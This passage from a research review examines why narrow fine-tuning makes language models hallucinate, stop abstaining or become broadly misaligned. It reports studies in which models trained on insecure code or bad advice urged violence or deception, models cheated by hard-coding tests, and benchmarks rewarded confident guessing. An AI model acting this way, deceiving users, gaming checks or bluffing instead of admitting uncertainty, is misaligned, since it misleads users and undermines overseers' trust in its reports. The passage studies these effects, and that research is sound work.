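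If a company fine-tunes its model on code and an employee then asks it about a lease, this view predicts that the model's knowledge of leases will be nearly intact, because function names and internal labels are more like random identifiers than like legal terms. Any errors should be scattered and occur where names collide, for example when a product shares its name with a city or a statute. The view does not explain the 19.5-point TruthfulQA decline that Schreiber and Goldstein measured after training on insecure code, since that training taught the model no new facts about health or law.

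The prediction also covers only what the model knows, not the confidence it states. None of these experiments on lost facts recorded stated confidence, and training on new facts can improve calibration in some settings. If stated confidence doesn't change, overconfidence on a remote subject should hardly rise, because few facts there would be lost. If answers given as "90% sure" on such a subject were right only 70% of the time, interference between similar facts would be an unlikely cause.

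## The view that fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering

A model can become less reliable without losing a single fact if it starts to answer questions on which it used to abstain. Fine-tuning might cause this because its examples rarely contain an abstention. The argument has four steps:

1. Every training example contains an answer.
2. Some of those answers lie beyond what the model knows.
3. Imitating them therefore rewards the model for answering whether or not it has the knowledge.
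4. This habit is not tied to the subject of the examples, so it spreads to other subjects.

If this view is right, a model fine-tuned on a company's code retains what it had learned about leases. But when an employee asks about a local tenancy rule the model never learned, it now invents one, whereas before fine-tuning it replied that it wasn't sure.

### An argument from 2023

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made an early form of this argument in a 2023 talk. In his example, as The Decoder reported it, the fine-tuning data include questions about the genre of Star Wars and the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model learned in pre-training that Star Wars is science fiction, training on the first question only teaches it to give answers it has already learned. But if "Solo" was missing from the pre-training data, the second question teaches it to produce a title it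 has no way of retrieving. Correct training answers can therefore teach a model to make things up. The people who write them can't easily prevent this, because they don't know what the model learned in pre-training.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that a model can learn one of two things from the "Solo" example. It can memorize one title, which is harmless, or it can learn a general way of responding, which in this case is to make up a title. Goldberg limits the argument to questions answered from memory and excludes tasks such as summarizing a supplied text. One reader of his post objected that training all the weights should add "Solo" to the model's knowledge, so the model would not be making anything up. Another cited OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT, an early assistant, which hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than the base model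 did. Both objections were fair, and Goldberg had offered no experiments to support his argument.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, puts the same idea in terms of probability. Let h be something the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't, such as a person's birthday, and let x be the demonstrator's reply. The best imitation available to the model is

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

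where P(h) is the probability the model gives to each possible birthday. Sampling a reply from this sum is equivalent to drawing a birthday from the model's guesses and then writing what someone who knew that birthday would write. The date is a guess, but the wording is that of a person who has looked it up.

If fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering, the model's text should lack any sign of doubt even when other measures still show uncertainty. When the model is unsure of a birthday, its token probabilities would still be spread over many dates, and repeated samples would still disagree, as they did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. The habit view therefore predicts fewer hedges and abstentions, possibly with no change in accuracy or in token-probability confidence.

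This view also predicts which examples most reduce a model's willingness to say "I don't know". As in the associative memory, training lowers the score of each alternative answer in proportion to its probability. Suppose an assistant would reply "I don't know" with probability 0.9 to a question it can't answer and 0.001 to one it can. Training on an answer to the first question then lowers the score of "I don't know" 900 times as much as training on an answer to the second. Fine-tuning only on facts the model already knows should therefore leave abstention mostly intact.

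### Guesses copied from unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a hypothesis they could test. When a model can't work out the answers to its unfamiliar training questions, it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer those questions usually have. The best such "blind guess" is a single distribution P over answers, the same for every question:

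P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Here sᵢ is the training signal for example i and L is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, P_unf is the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix whenever a test question was unfamiliar.

They tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of academic exam questions. In one training set, the correct answers were split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar questions, and among all four letters for familiar ones. The tuned model favored the correct letter on familiar test questions, but its predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C as the questions became less familiar. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were also split evenly among all four letters, the predictions moved towards 25% for each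 letter instead.

Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. They also trained a control model with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity. It gave the reply about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the difference came from which examples had the label.

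Like Schulman's talk, the work by Kang and colleagues is now part of the history of this view. It supports the first three steps of the argument but doesn't test the fourth, because they took all their test questions from the same datasets as the training questions.

### Abstention lost on other subjects

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, provide more direct evidence that the habit spreads. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on PISTOL, a set of questions about invented facts, until it reproduced the training answers perfectly. Before and after fine-tuning, they asked the model whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, who died after the model's pre-training data ended. Before fine-tuning, the model replied that it was not aware of such an announcement and asked for more context. After full fine-tuning it answered "The death of a 14-year-old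 boy", and after LoRA it answered "Ringo Starr's".

In a larger test, Shen and colleagues used questions about fictitious things, which no model should be able to answer. They had first checked that their models abstained appropriately on unseen data. After training on PISTOL, a synthetic dataset, one model gave no abstentions that human judges found acceptable, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The results were similar after training on real news from 2025. After training on TOFU, another synthetic dataset, the LoRA model still abstained on 13% of the questions, while the fully fine-tuned model abstained on none. A Qwen model of similar size never abstained after full fine-tuning and abstained on 5–15% of questions after LoRA.

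Full training did not solve the problem. The model memorized every new fact, but it also stopped abstaining, so Goldberg's harmless and harmful outcomes can happen together.

Shen and colleagues also looked at activations in the model's last layer, projected onto the main directions of variation among the fictitious questions. Before fine-tuning, questions about well-known facts formed one group, and the PISTOL and TOFU questions lay apart from it. After full fine-tuning on PISTOL, the TOFU questions were indistinguishable from the well-known facts, although the model had never seen any of them. LoRA also reduced the separation. Shen and colleagues relate this movement to abstention with an inequality:

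|change in abstention| ≤ L × ‖W_U‖ × mean ‖h_after − h_before‖

Here h is the last-layer activation for an unanswerable question, W_U is the matrix that turns activations into token scores, and L is an upper limit on how fast the tendency to abstain can change with those scores. A large drop in abstention therefore requires a large change in activations, but activations can change a lot without affecting abstention.

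Their remedy, SEAT, freezes a random 80% of the weights and adds a copy of each training question with a made-up name in place of the real subject. A KL penalty keeps the model's output on these copies close to that of the untuned model. After training on PISTOL, Llama abstained on 95% of the fictitious questions with both freezing and the penalty, 81% with freezing alone and 63% with the penalty alone. With SEAT, models tuned on one synthetic set also abstained on 91–96% of questions from the other. Shen and colleagues write that the competing methods all did worse on this test than on the fictitious questions, but they give scores only for SEAT. Recall on factual questions averaged 99%, so the models weren't refusing everything.

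The penalty's partial success suggests that some of the damage occurs because the model fails to separate the names in the training data from other names in similar questions. But the study has no control tuned only on facts the model already knew, so we can't tell whether the new facts removed the abstentions or whether training on many short questions with short answers would have been enough.

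### What the tuned model still represents

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, found that fine-tuning does not destroy the model's ability to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, despite the overlap in the last layer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and then trained a linear classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's activations. It performed well at every layer. A classifier trained on the untuned model also worked on the tuned one without retraining, so the tuned model still represented the distinction in much the same way.

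The two findings don't have to conflict. Two groups of points can overlap when projected onto a few directions but separate along another, which a trained classifier can find. The HotpotQA fine-tuning may also have been less damaging than Shen and colleagues'. Across five sets of test questions, the HotpotQA model still refused unanswerable questions 31 percentage points more often than answerable ones, whereas Shen and colleagues' fully tuned models never abstained on the fictitious questions. But the classifier's unanswerable questions came from FalseQA, a set of questions built on false premises, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize their wording.

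If the distinction survives, abstention should be easy to bring back. Shi, Wang and colleagues trained the tuned model on examples of honest abstention, and abstention largely recovered within 60 update steps. But a model that had never abstained might learn to say "I don't know" just as quickly, and they would need to test one to rule that out. Their second repair is stronger evidence because it involves no further training. They returned selected neurons, about 20% of the parameters, to their values before fine-tuning and added a small correction. The gap in refusals rose from 31 to 43 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (30.7% before the repair and 30.3% after). This fits the view that fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering, since the model still has most of what it needs to abstain.

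### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to answer everything, without any imitation. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Early supporters of the habit view expected reinforcement learning to fix the problem. Schulman suggested that it could teach a model when to express uncertainty, Goldberg argued that nothing else would work, and according to the forum post, an overconfident model would receive less reward. Whether an overconfident model does receive less depends on how the reward treats a wrong answer compared with an abstention.

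Kang and colleagues showed this with two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained on them when abstaining scored 0. Under the second scheme, an answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is above 0.6.

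Most reinforcement learning on math problems gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models this way on about 40,000 solvable competition problems. In each prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable problems, including some they had made by removing a necessary detail or making it vague. For example, they changed "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" to "the set of some positive integers". Refusals fell in every model, in some cases by more than 80%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after.

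The models also refused less often on SelfAware, a set of factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. This is the best evidence for the fourth step of the argument, because the training was entirely mathematical and these questions are about general knowledge. Interference between similar facts is an unlikely explanation, since the math problems taught the models no facts about the topics in SelfAware.

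Shi, Zhao and Song then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table shows how often each model refused unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

| Model | Word problems: solvable only | Word problems: 10% unanswerable | SelfAware: solvable only | SelfAware: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
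| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The restored refusals carried over to factual questions, strongly in the three larger models. In the smallest model, refusals didn't rise much until 30% of the problems in the training mix were unanswerable. With 10% unanswerable problems, math accuracy mostly fell by 5 points or less, though it fell by 10 points on one small contest set.

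"Restored" may be the wrong word, however, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems after the mixed training, compared with 30% before any reinforcement learning. The high SelfAware scores are also hard to interpret, because Shi, Zhao and Song measured accuracy on answerable questions only in math. A model that replied "I don't know" to anything other than a complete math problem would score 100%. Their result shows that refusal spread to factual questions, but not that the models refused the right ones.

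Follow-up work in 2026 has focused on remedies. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) takes the hallucination tax as established and uses the same unanswerable problems to train a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain and explain what information is missing. The trained model also outperformed its starting model on SelfAware. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for "I don't know" and finds that its size directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Both results fit the claim that incentives determine how often a model abstains. The original comparison still needs an independent repeat that measures refusals on factual questions before and after training on solvable math alone.

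### Tests that favor guessing

Kalai and colleagues extend the incentive argument from training rewards to the benchmarks developers use to judge their models. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that never expresses uncertainty will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine use this scoring. The tenth gives partial credit for "I don't know", but may still score it below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

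This could affect narrow fine-tuning even if the training itself had no effect on abstention. A company that saves several versions of its model during training and keeps the one that scores highest on a coding test will tend to select the version that guesses most readily. The company need not intend this and would not notice it from the test score.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a stated confidence target t to existing tests. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

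p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. With a target of 0.75 it should cost 3, although the paper gives the penalty as 2. The instructions would state the target, so that a model could adjust how readily it answered.

The argument establishes which behavior earns the highest score on a given test, but not that a model trained for that score on one subject will also guess on others. The fall in SelfAware refusals after math training does show this, but only for reinforcement learning with this particular reward.

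### The objection from name overlap

The strongest evidence against the habit view comes from Kaplan and colleagues. They found that, with equal numbers of unknown facts, fine-tuning on invented places with realistic names did far more damage than fine-tuning on random identifiers. They find this difficult to reconcile with a purely behavioral account, because a habit of answering should form equally well with either kind of name.

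The conclusion holds for the damage they measured. But they tested only questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning, so they could not have detected whether the model abstained less often afterward. A model trained on the random identifiers could have begun to answer every question, including those about places that don't exist, and still have correctly answered that Milan is in Italy.

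Another measurement by Kaplan and colleagues is compatible with such a loss. They tracked how far the model's internal representations of real places moved from the original during training, measured as 1 minus cosine similarity. Within the first epoch, the shift was about 5% with both kinds of name. It then stayed at that level with random identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like places. They attribute the shared 5% to the model learning the question-and-answer format. This could include learning that every question gets an answer, but the experiment did not test that.

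The objection does defeat a strong version of the habit view, in which the habit also explains why models get facts wrong that they got right before fine-tuning. A tendency to answer would not make a model replace a right answer with a wrong one. The evidence so far fits an account in which interference causes most of these errors and the habit causes models to abstain less often.

### An experiment to separate habit from interference

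A decisive experiment would combine the two designs. It would start from an assistant that reliably abstains and fine-tune copies of it on equal numbers of known facts, facts about places with random identifiers, and facts about name-like places. It would then test each copy on known facts about real places, on new invented places with realistic names, and on a remote subject such as invented statutes, where the right response is to abstain. The two views predict different results:

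| Training facts | Interference predicts | Habit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Little change | Little change |
| Random identifiers | Little change | Fewer abstentions on places and statutes |
| Name-like places | More errors on real places, fewer abstentions on invented places | Fewer abstentions on places and statutes |

The random identifiers are the critical condition. If the model still places Milan in Italy but invents the contents of a statute that doesn't exist, it has stopped abstaining when it doesn't know the answer, while keeping its factual knowledge. If training on known facts has the same effect, the form of the examples is enough to cause it, and the argument doesn't need its second step.

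Before fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues' model represented PISTOL and TOFU questions similarly to each other and separately from questions about known facts. If a model represents all unfamiliar subjects partly alike, then teaching it answers about some of them could, through ordinary interference, make it less likely to say "I don't know" about the rest. The habit of answering would then be a special case of interference, with unfamiliarity as the shared feature. An experimenter could test this by measuring, before training, how similarly the model represents the identifiers and the statutes, and then checking whether that similarity predicts which abstentions disappear.

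The experiment should also ask the model to state its confidence in every answer, because the evidence for this view comes mainly from counting abstentions. A model that answers more often could still state its confidence accurately. The extra answers would then do little harm, because a user who read "20% sure" would know that the answer was probably wrong.

The habit view can't easily explain why, in Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison, the model trained on insecure code became so much less truthful than the control model trained on secure code. Every request gets an answer in both sets of training examples, so a habit of answering should appear in both models and largely cancel out when they are compared.

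## The view that narrow training changes a general disposition

GPT-4o became much less truthful after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, and neither interference between facts nor a habit of answering easily explains the difference. A third explanation is that the model learns to imitate the kind of author its training examples imply. A programmer who hands over insecure code without mentioning the flaw is careless or dishonest, and a model that imitates this programmer may begin to write like such a person on any subject. On this view, fine-tuning changes the character the model plays and leaves most of its knowledge in place, so the employee with the lease might get a wrong answer about a rule that the model still represents correctly.

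### Insecure code and its controls

Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed vulnerability. On other subjects, the model then sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, or called for the eradication of humanity. This did not happen with a model trained on secure code, or with one trained on insecure code that users had requested for a security class. The result for the security class suggests that the effect depends on the intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

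How often the model misbehaved depended heavily on the questions. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that the team selected afterwards because they had drawn interesting behavior from the model, compared with 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and scored several kinds of behavior separately. Higher is better in every row.

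| Test | Untuned | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (accuracy) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Deception questions (accuracy) | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Sentence completions (alignment) | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Harmful requests (refusals) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

On TruthfulQA, the insecure-code model scored 12 points lower than untuned GPT-4o and the secure-code model scored 7.5 points higher, which accounts for the 19.5-point gap between them. The secure-code model's gain fits the disposition view, since examples of careful work might make a model more careful in general. It also shows that a TruthfulQA score can move by several points after training unrelated to its questions, so a small change on this test is weak evidence for any conclusion.

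The model still refused almost all harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training. The tuned models differed most on the deception questions, by 23 points. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that supplying insecure code without saying so is closer to deception than to general misalignment. If they are right, the disposition that spreads is fairly specific, and it directly affects whether a user can trust an answer.

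### Characters learned in pre-training

Training on other kinds of bad examples has the same effect as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, car maintenance, personal finance and math, along with a correct, an obviously incorrect and a subtly incorrect answer to each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of incorrect answer in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not cause misalignment.

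A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed about as much as the safety-trained version. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model. The model wrote its own answers in that experiment, so it can't have copied a bad character from someone else's text.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters in pre-training, including dishonest and malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. A simple way to write this is as a mixture over characters c:

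P(answer | question) = Σ_c P(answer | question, c) P(c)

Suppose a malicious character starts with a weight of one in a thousand, and each bad training answer is 50 times as likely to come from this character as from the usual assistant. By Bayes' rule, each bad example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. After three examples, the odds go from 999 to 1 against to about 125 to 1 in favor. Gradient descent shifts the odds much more slowly than this idealized calculation, but in the same direction. Because P(c), the weight on each character, applies to every question, answers about history change along with answers about cars.

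The formula doesn't explain why the model becomes bad in general, since a character who is wrong only about cars would fit the examples just as well. One plausible reason is that such characters are rare in pre-training text, so they start with a much lower weight.

### Turning a character up and down

To look for these characters inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large set. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked 1,000 whose activity had risen most on a set of test prompts. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations in a middle layer:

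h′ = h + α d

Here h is the activation at a token, d is the feature's direction, and α sets how strongly to turn the feature up or, if negative, down. For ten features, turning the feature up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made the tuned models less misaligned. The one that had the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the set studied. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

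This is causal evidence that a general internal change drives the harmful behavior, but it is less clear that the same change drives false answers. Turning up the toxic persona led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. Similarly, models tuned on insecure code gave fewer incorrect answers than those tuned on bad advice, but more often mentioned a desire for control. A single scale from good to bad therefore doesn't describe the results well, because a model could drift towards a character who is malicious but accurate, or towards one who means no harm but gets things wrong.

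Wang and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to measuring abstention. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated by changing, skipping or hard-coding the tests meant to check them, and fine-tuned a control on answers that didn't cheat. The model trained on cheating scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but it answered questions about events after its training data ended, and questions that required tools it didn't have, more often than the control did. Both models were trained on answers, so a learned habit of answering should have affected them about equally.

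An o3-mini model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning also answered more questions that required tools it lacked, but not more questions about later events. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it more likely to answer the questions about later events, although the same feature had not increased factual errors. A change of character may therefore make a model abstain less without changing how often it is wrong about things it knows.

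Wang and colleagues easily reversed most of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Training on 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. A few behaviors on a broader test did not return fully to their starting level. The fast recovery suggests that the model's knowledge was not heavily damaged, since 120 coding examples can't reteach it medicine or law. But the score measured malice, and they did not use it to track factual accuracy.

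Fine-tuning on a company's ordinary code, with its usual share of bugs, probably carries little risk of producing a malicious assistant. In mixtures of good and bad examples, 25% bad answers were enough to cause misalignment with health advice, but with code it took 75%. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real projects. After excluding versions of the model that had become incoherent, they found misalignment below 1%. Such a model might still be slightly less truthful, because misalignment and untruthfulness don't always occur together.

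### Losing truthfulness without becoming harmful

Schreiber and Goldstein compared insecure-code models with controls in runs on twelve open models. The insecure-code model did significantly worse than its control on TruthfulQA in 13 runs, and on their test of harmful and deceptive sentence completions in 7. Only 5 of the 15 runs that showed either effect showed both.

That overlap is about what chance would produce. Of the 23 runs with usable results on the completions, about 4 (13 × 7 / 23) would be expected to show both effects if the two were unrelated. With so few runs, a moderate link could easily go unnoticed, but a single disposition that makes a model both harmful and untruthful should have produced a larger overlap. Models also lost truthfulness at sizes where they never became harmful. Both 8-billion-parameter Llama models became less truthful, although consistent misalignment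 appeared only above 200 billion parameters.

Training on reckless medical advice also separated misalignment from loss of truthfulness. All twelve models became misaligned, which is unsurprising because many of the completions concern safety and harm. Only seven became significantly less truthful on TruthfulQA, although the other five had also learned to give dangerous medical advice. Larger models tended to lose more truthfulness (r = 0.72).

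Schreiber and Goldstein report that 10 of the 12 models had the same truthfulness result after both kinds of training, which would suggest that some models are more susceptible than others. But their count of affected code models matches the results for only one of the two seeds. With the other seed, two models that they list as unaffected in both domains lost truthfulness after training on code. If a loss with either seed counts, the agreement falls to 8 of 12.

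### Stopping training early

If bad examples change a model's character only after it has learned the task, stopping early should keep the skill and avoid the side effect. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the latest one that was not significantly less truthful than its control. They found such a copy in 11 of the 13 affected code runs, and these copies had learned, on average, 99% of the task of writing insecure code.

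In the remaining two runs, truthfulness fell as the model learned the task, or before. The last safe copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had made no measurable progress on the task. In a DeepSeek base model, truthfulness and code security fell together so closely (r = 0.89) that early stopping could not separate them. Schreiber and Goldstein interpret this as the model learning something general, such as "be deceptive", and writing insecure code as a special case of it. This is the purest form of the disposition view, and it fits a minority of the runs.

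In the other 11, the model appears to learn the narrow task before its other behavior changes. Early stopping also worked in four of the seven models that became less truthful after medical training, where success means keeping at least 90% of the training progress. Schreiber and Goldstein report four of six because they exclude a model that had no safe copy.

"Safe" here means only that the difference was not statistically significant, so a smaller loss could remain. In two of the 11 code runs, the last safe copy came at step 40, almost at the end of training. Those runs may have crossed the threshold by chance rather than because the model's disposition changed late. The practical advice for a company is still sound, since checking truthfulness during training takes few resources compared with the training itself. A test for harmful behavior is not an adequate substitute, because it would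 have missed 8 of the 13 runs that lost truthfulness.

### Hallucination after training on bad examples

EMERGE, the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, measures false answers in free text. Its hallucination score uses 200 questions from TruthfulQA and 200 from HaluEval, a set of general knowledge questions. Each model answers every question ten times, and two other models judge the answers against a reference. EMERGE expresses the change as a share of the room a model had left to get worse:

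Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

Here r is the share of false answers, so a Δ of 1 would mean that every answer had become false. Ten of the thirteen datasets had enough hallucination questions left after questions from the training domain were removed, and the table gives averages over those ten.

| Model | False before tuning | Rise (points) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 30.5% | 50.5 | 0.73 |
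| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 33.4 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 20.1 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.7% | 15.3 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.7% | 18.7 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.8% | 14.0 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23.5% | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.7% | 0.1 | 0.00 |

These are large effects on subjects outside the training data. The average Δ was 0.25 for the models trained on bad answers and 0.03 for the matched controls, which were trained on good answers to the same prompts. Features shared by both kinds of training, such as the format and the practice at answering, can therefore explain little of the rise. The effect also wasn't limited to popular misconceptions, since Δ was 0.26 on HaluEval, close to the 0.30 on TruthfulQA.

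Lost knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause either. On tests of science questions, math problems and instruction following, models trained on bad examples lost 1.4 points on average, while the controls gained 0.1. Models that lost more capability hallucinated somewhat more, but the correlation was weak (−0.27). Ministral-3-14B is a partial exception. It lost 6.7 points and gave incoherent answers much more often, so general damage may explain part of its very large rise in hallucination.

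EMERGE leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, so the rate can rise if a model starts guessing on questions it used to abstain on, even if its other answers don't change. The paper's printed rubrics don't specify whether "I don't know" counts as a refusal or as a truthful answer to these questions. But across all behaviors, average refusal rates changed by at most about six points, which is too little to account for the largest rises in the hallucination rate.

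The exact sizes are also somewhat uncertain. For each of the six models with a clear rise, the average Δ is slightly below the 95% interval the paper gives for it. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average is 0.406 and the interval is 0.435 to 0.463. The error is small compared with the difference from the controls.

Most of the ten datasets consist of wrong answers or bad advice. A model that learns to give false advice about cars and then gives false answers about history is doing much the same thing on a very different subject, so "answer incorrectly" may describe the learned disposition better than "be malicious". Hallucination hardly increased in the two most recently released models. For Qwen3.8-27B, this may be because LoRA left much of its unusual architecture untouched, and the model's other behaviors barely changed either.

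Gemma-4-31B did change, but mostly on deception, which EMERGE measures with questions from the MASK benchmark. These questions pressure a model to deny a fact it has been told is true. Gemma-4-31B already denied the fact 70% of the time before tuning, and that rate rose by 12 points after tuning. It still gave false answers to plain questions as often as before.

Across all the models, Δ on the MASK questions averaged 0.43 after training on bad examples and −0.11 for the controls, which were trained on good answers and became slightly more honest. The judges were less reliable on this test than on hallucination. Their agreement with a human annotator, corrected for chance, was 0.44 and 0.36, compared with 0.71 and 0.89 for hallucination.

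EMERGE seems to conflict with the separation Schreiber and Goldstein found between truthfulness and harm. Among its tuned models, hallucination correlated with the average of all eight behaviors more closely than any other behavior did (rank correlation 0.92). In the insecure code results alone, ranking the eight models by hallucination gave the same order as ranking them by that average.

The results may differ partly because the studies measure effects differently. Schreiber and Goldstein recorded whether each effect reached significance, not how large it was, while EMERGE compares sizes and includes hallucination in the average. EMERGE's correlation also partly reflects how much each model changes under any fine-tuning. A model that changes easily can get worse at everything without a single disposition causing it. Gemma-4-31B's result is one reason to think that several dispositions are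 involved and that they often, but not always, change together.

### Giving false answers while still favoring the true ones

These tests show that a tuned model gives more false answers, but not whether it can still tell that they are false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) addressed this with harmless math problems, trivia, and questions about cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write a wrong answer to each, then rewrite it three times to make it more wrong. Another model sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. In one example, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid at the mildest level, in London at the middle one, and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest.

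Qwen3.6-27B was fine-tuned on each level. When the training data was math, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after the mildest training and over 60% after the most extreme. In all four fields, the less probability the untuned model gave to the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them.

To measure which answers the model still favored, the researchers gave it new questions from the same field, each with the true answer and one answer from each of the five levels of wrongness. They rotated the answers through the letters A to F and recorded the probability the model gave to each letter. After fine-tuning, the model still favored the true answer, even though its free-text answers were about as wrong as those it had been trained on.

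Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used a third measure, a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The probe became worse at separating true answers from answers at the level of wrongness the model was trained to produce. So the fine-tuning had changed more than the model's choice of words, and the claim that the model "knows but won't say" is too strong. The model's written answers, its choices from a list and the probe's results no longer agreed.

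A multiple-choice exam scored from letter probabilities could show almost no change in a tuned model whose written answers had become false. An increase in false answers is therefore weaker evidence that a model has lost knowledge, including in the results of Schreiber and Goldstein and of EMERGE.

The study seems to contradict Wang and colleagues on the role of obvious errors. They found that subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice. This may be because their grader classed satirical or absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obviously incorrect advice gave more of those answers. The advice in their training data was also often dangerous, so its harmfulness may have mattered more than how unbelievable it was.

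### Teaching one false fact in two ways

Absurd answers differ from mild ones in more than how believable they are, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also changed one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B strongly favored, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and trained it to state the opposite. Some models learned from answers written under an instruction to assert the false fact. Others learned from answers written under a detailed story of a world in which it was true. The instruction and the story did not appear in the training data. The probe then gave a measure of how well the true fact had survived:

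surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false ones) / s

Here s is the spread of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. All the models asserted the false fact. Among the models trained on the instructed answers, those that retained the true fact better were more misaligned (r = 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). Story-based training replaced the true fact more thoroughly and caused less misalignment for all 12 facts on one set of questions and for 11 on the other.

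Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that misalignment comes from the conflict between what a model states and what it still represents as true. The study covered only twelve facts, and the two kinds of training data also differed in wording, but the result fits the disposition view. A writer who asserts something they believe is false is lying. Taking on a liar's character gives the model a reason to mislead people about other things, while taking on the character of a writer who is sincerely mistaken does not.

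The finding applies more narrowly than its practical message suggests. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues excluded candidate facts on which the model had no firm prior view, all of which concerned events after its training data ended. Much of what a company teaches a model is also new to it. For example, the model has no earlier belief about the names of internal functions and products that could survive training and conflict with what it is taught.

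### What should happen to confidence

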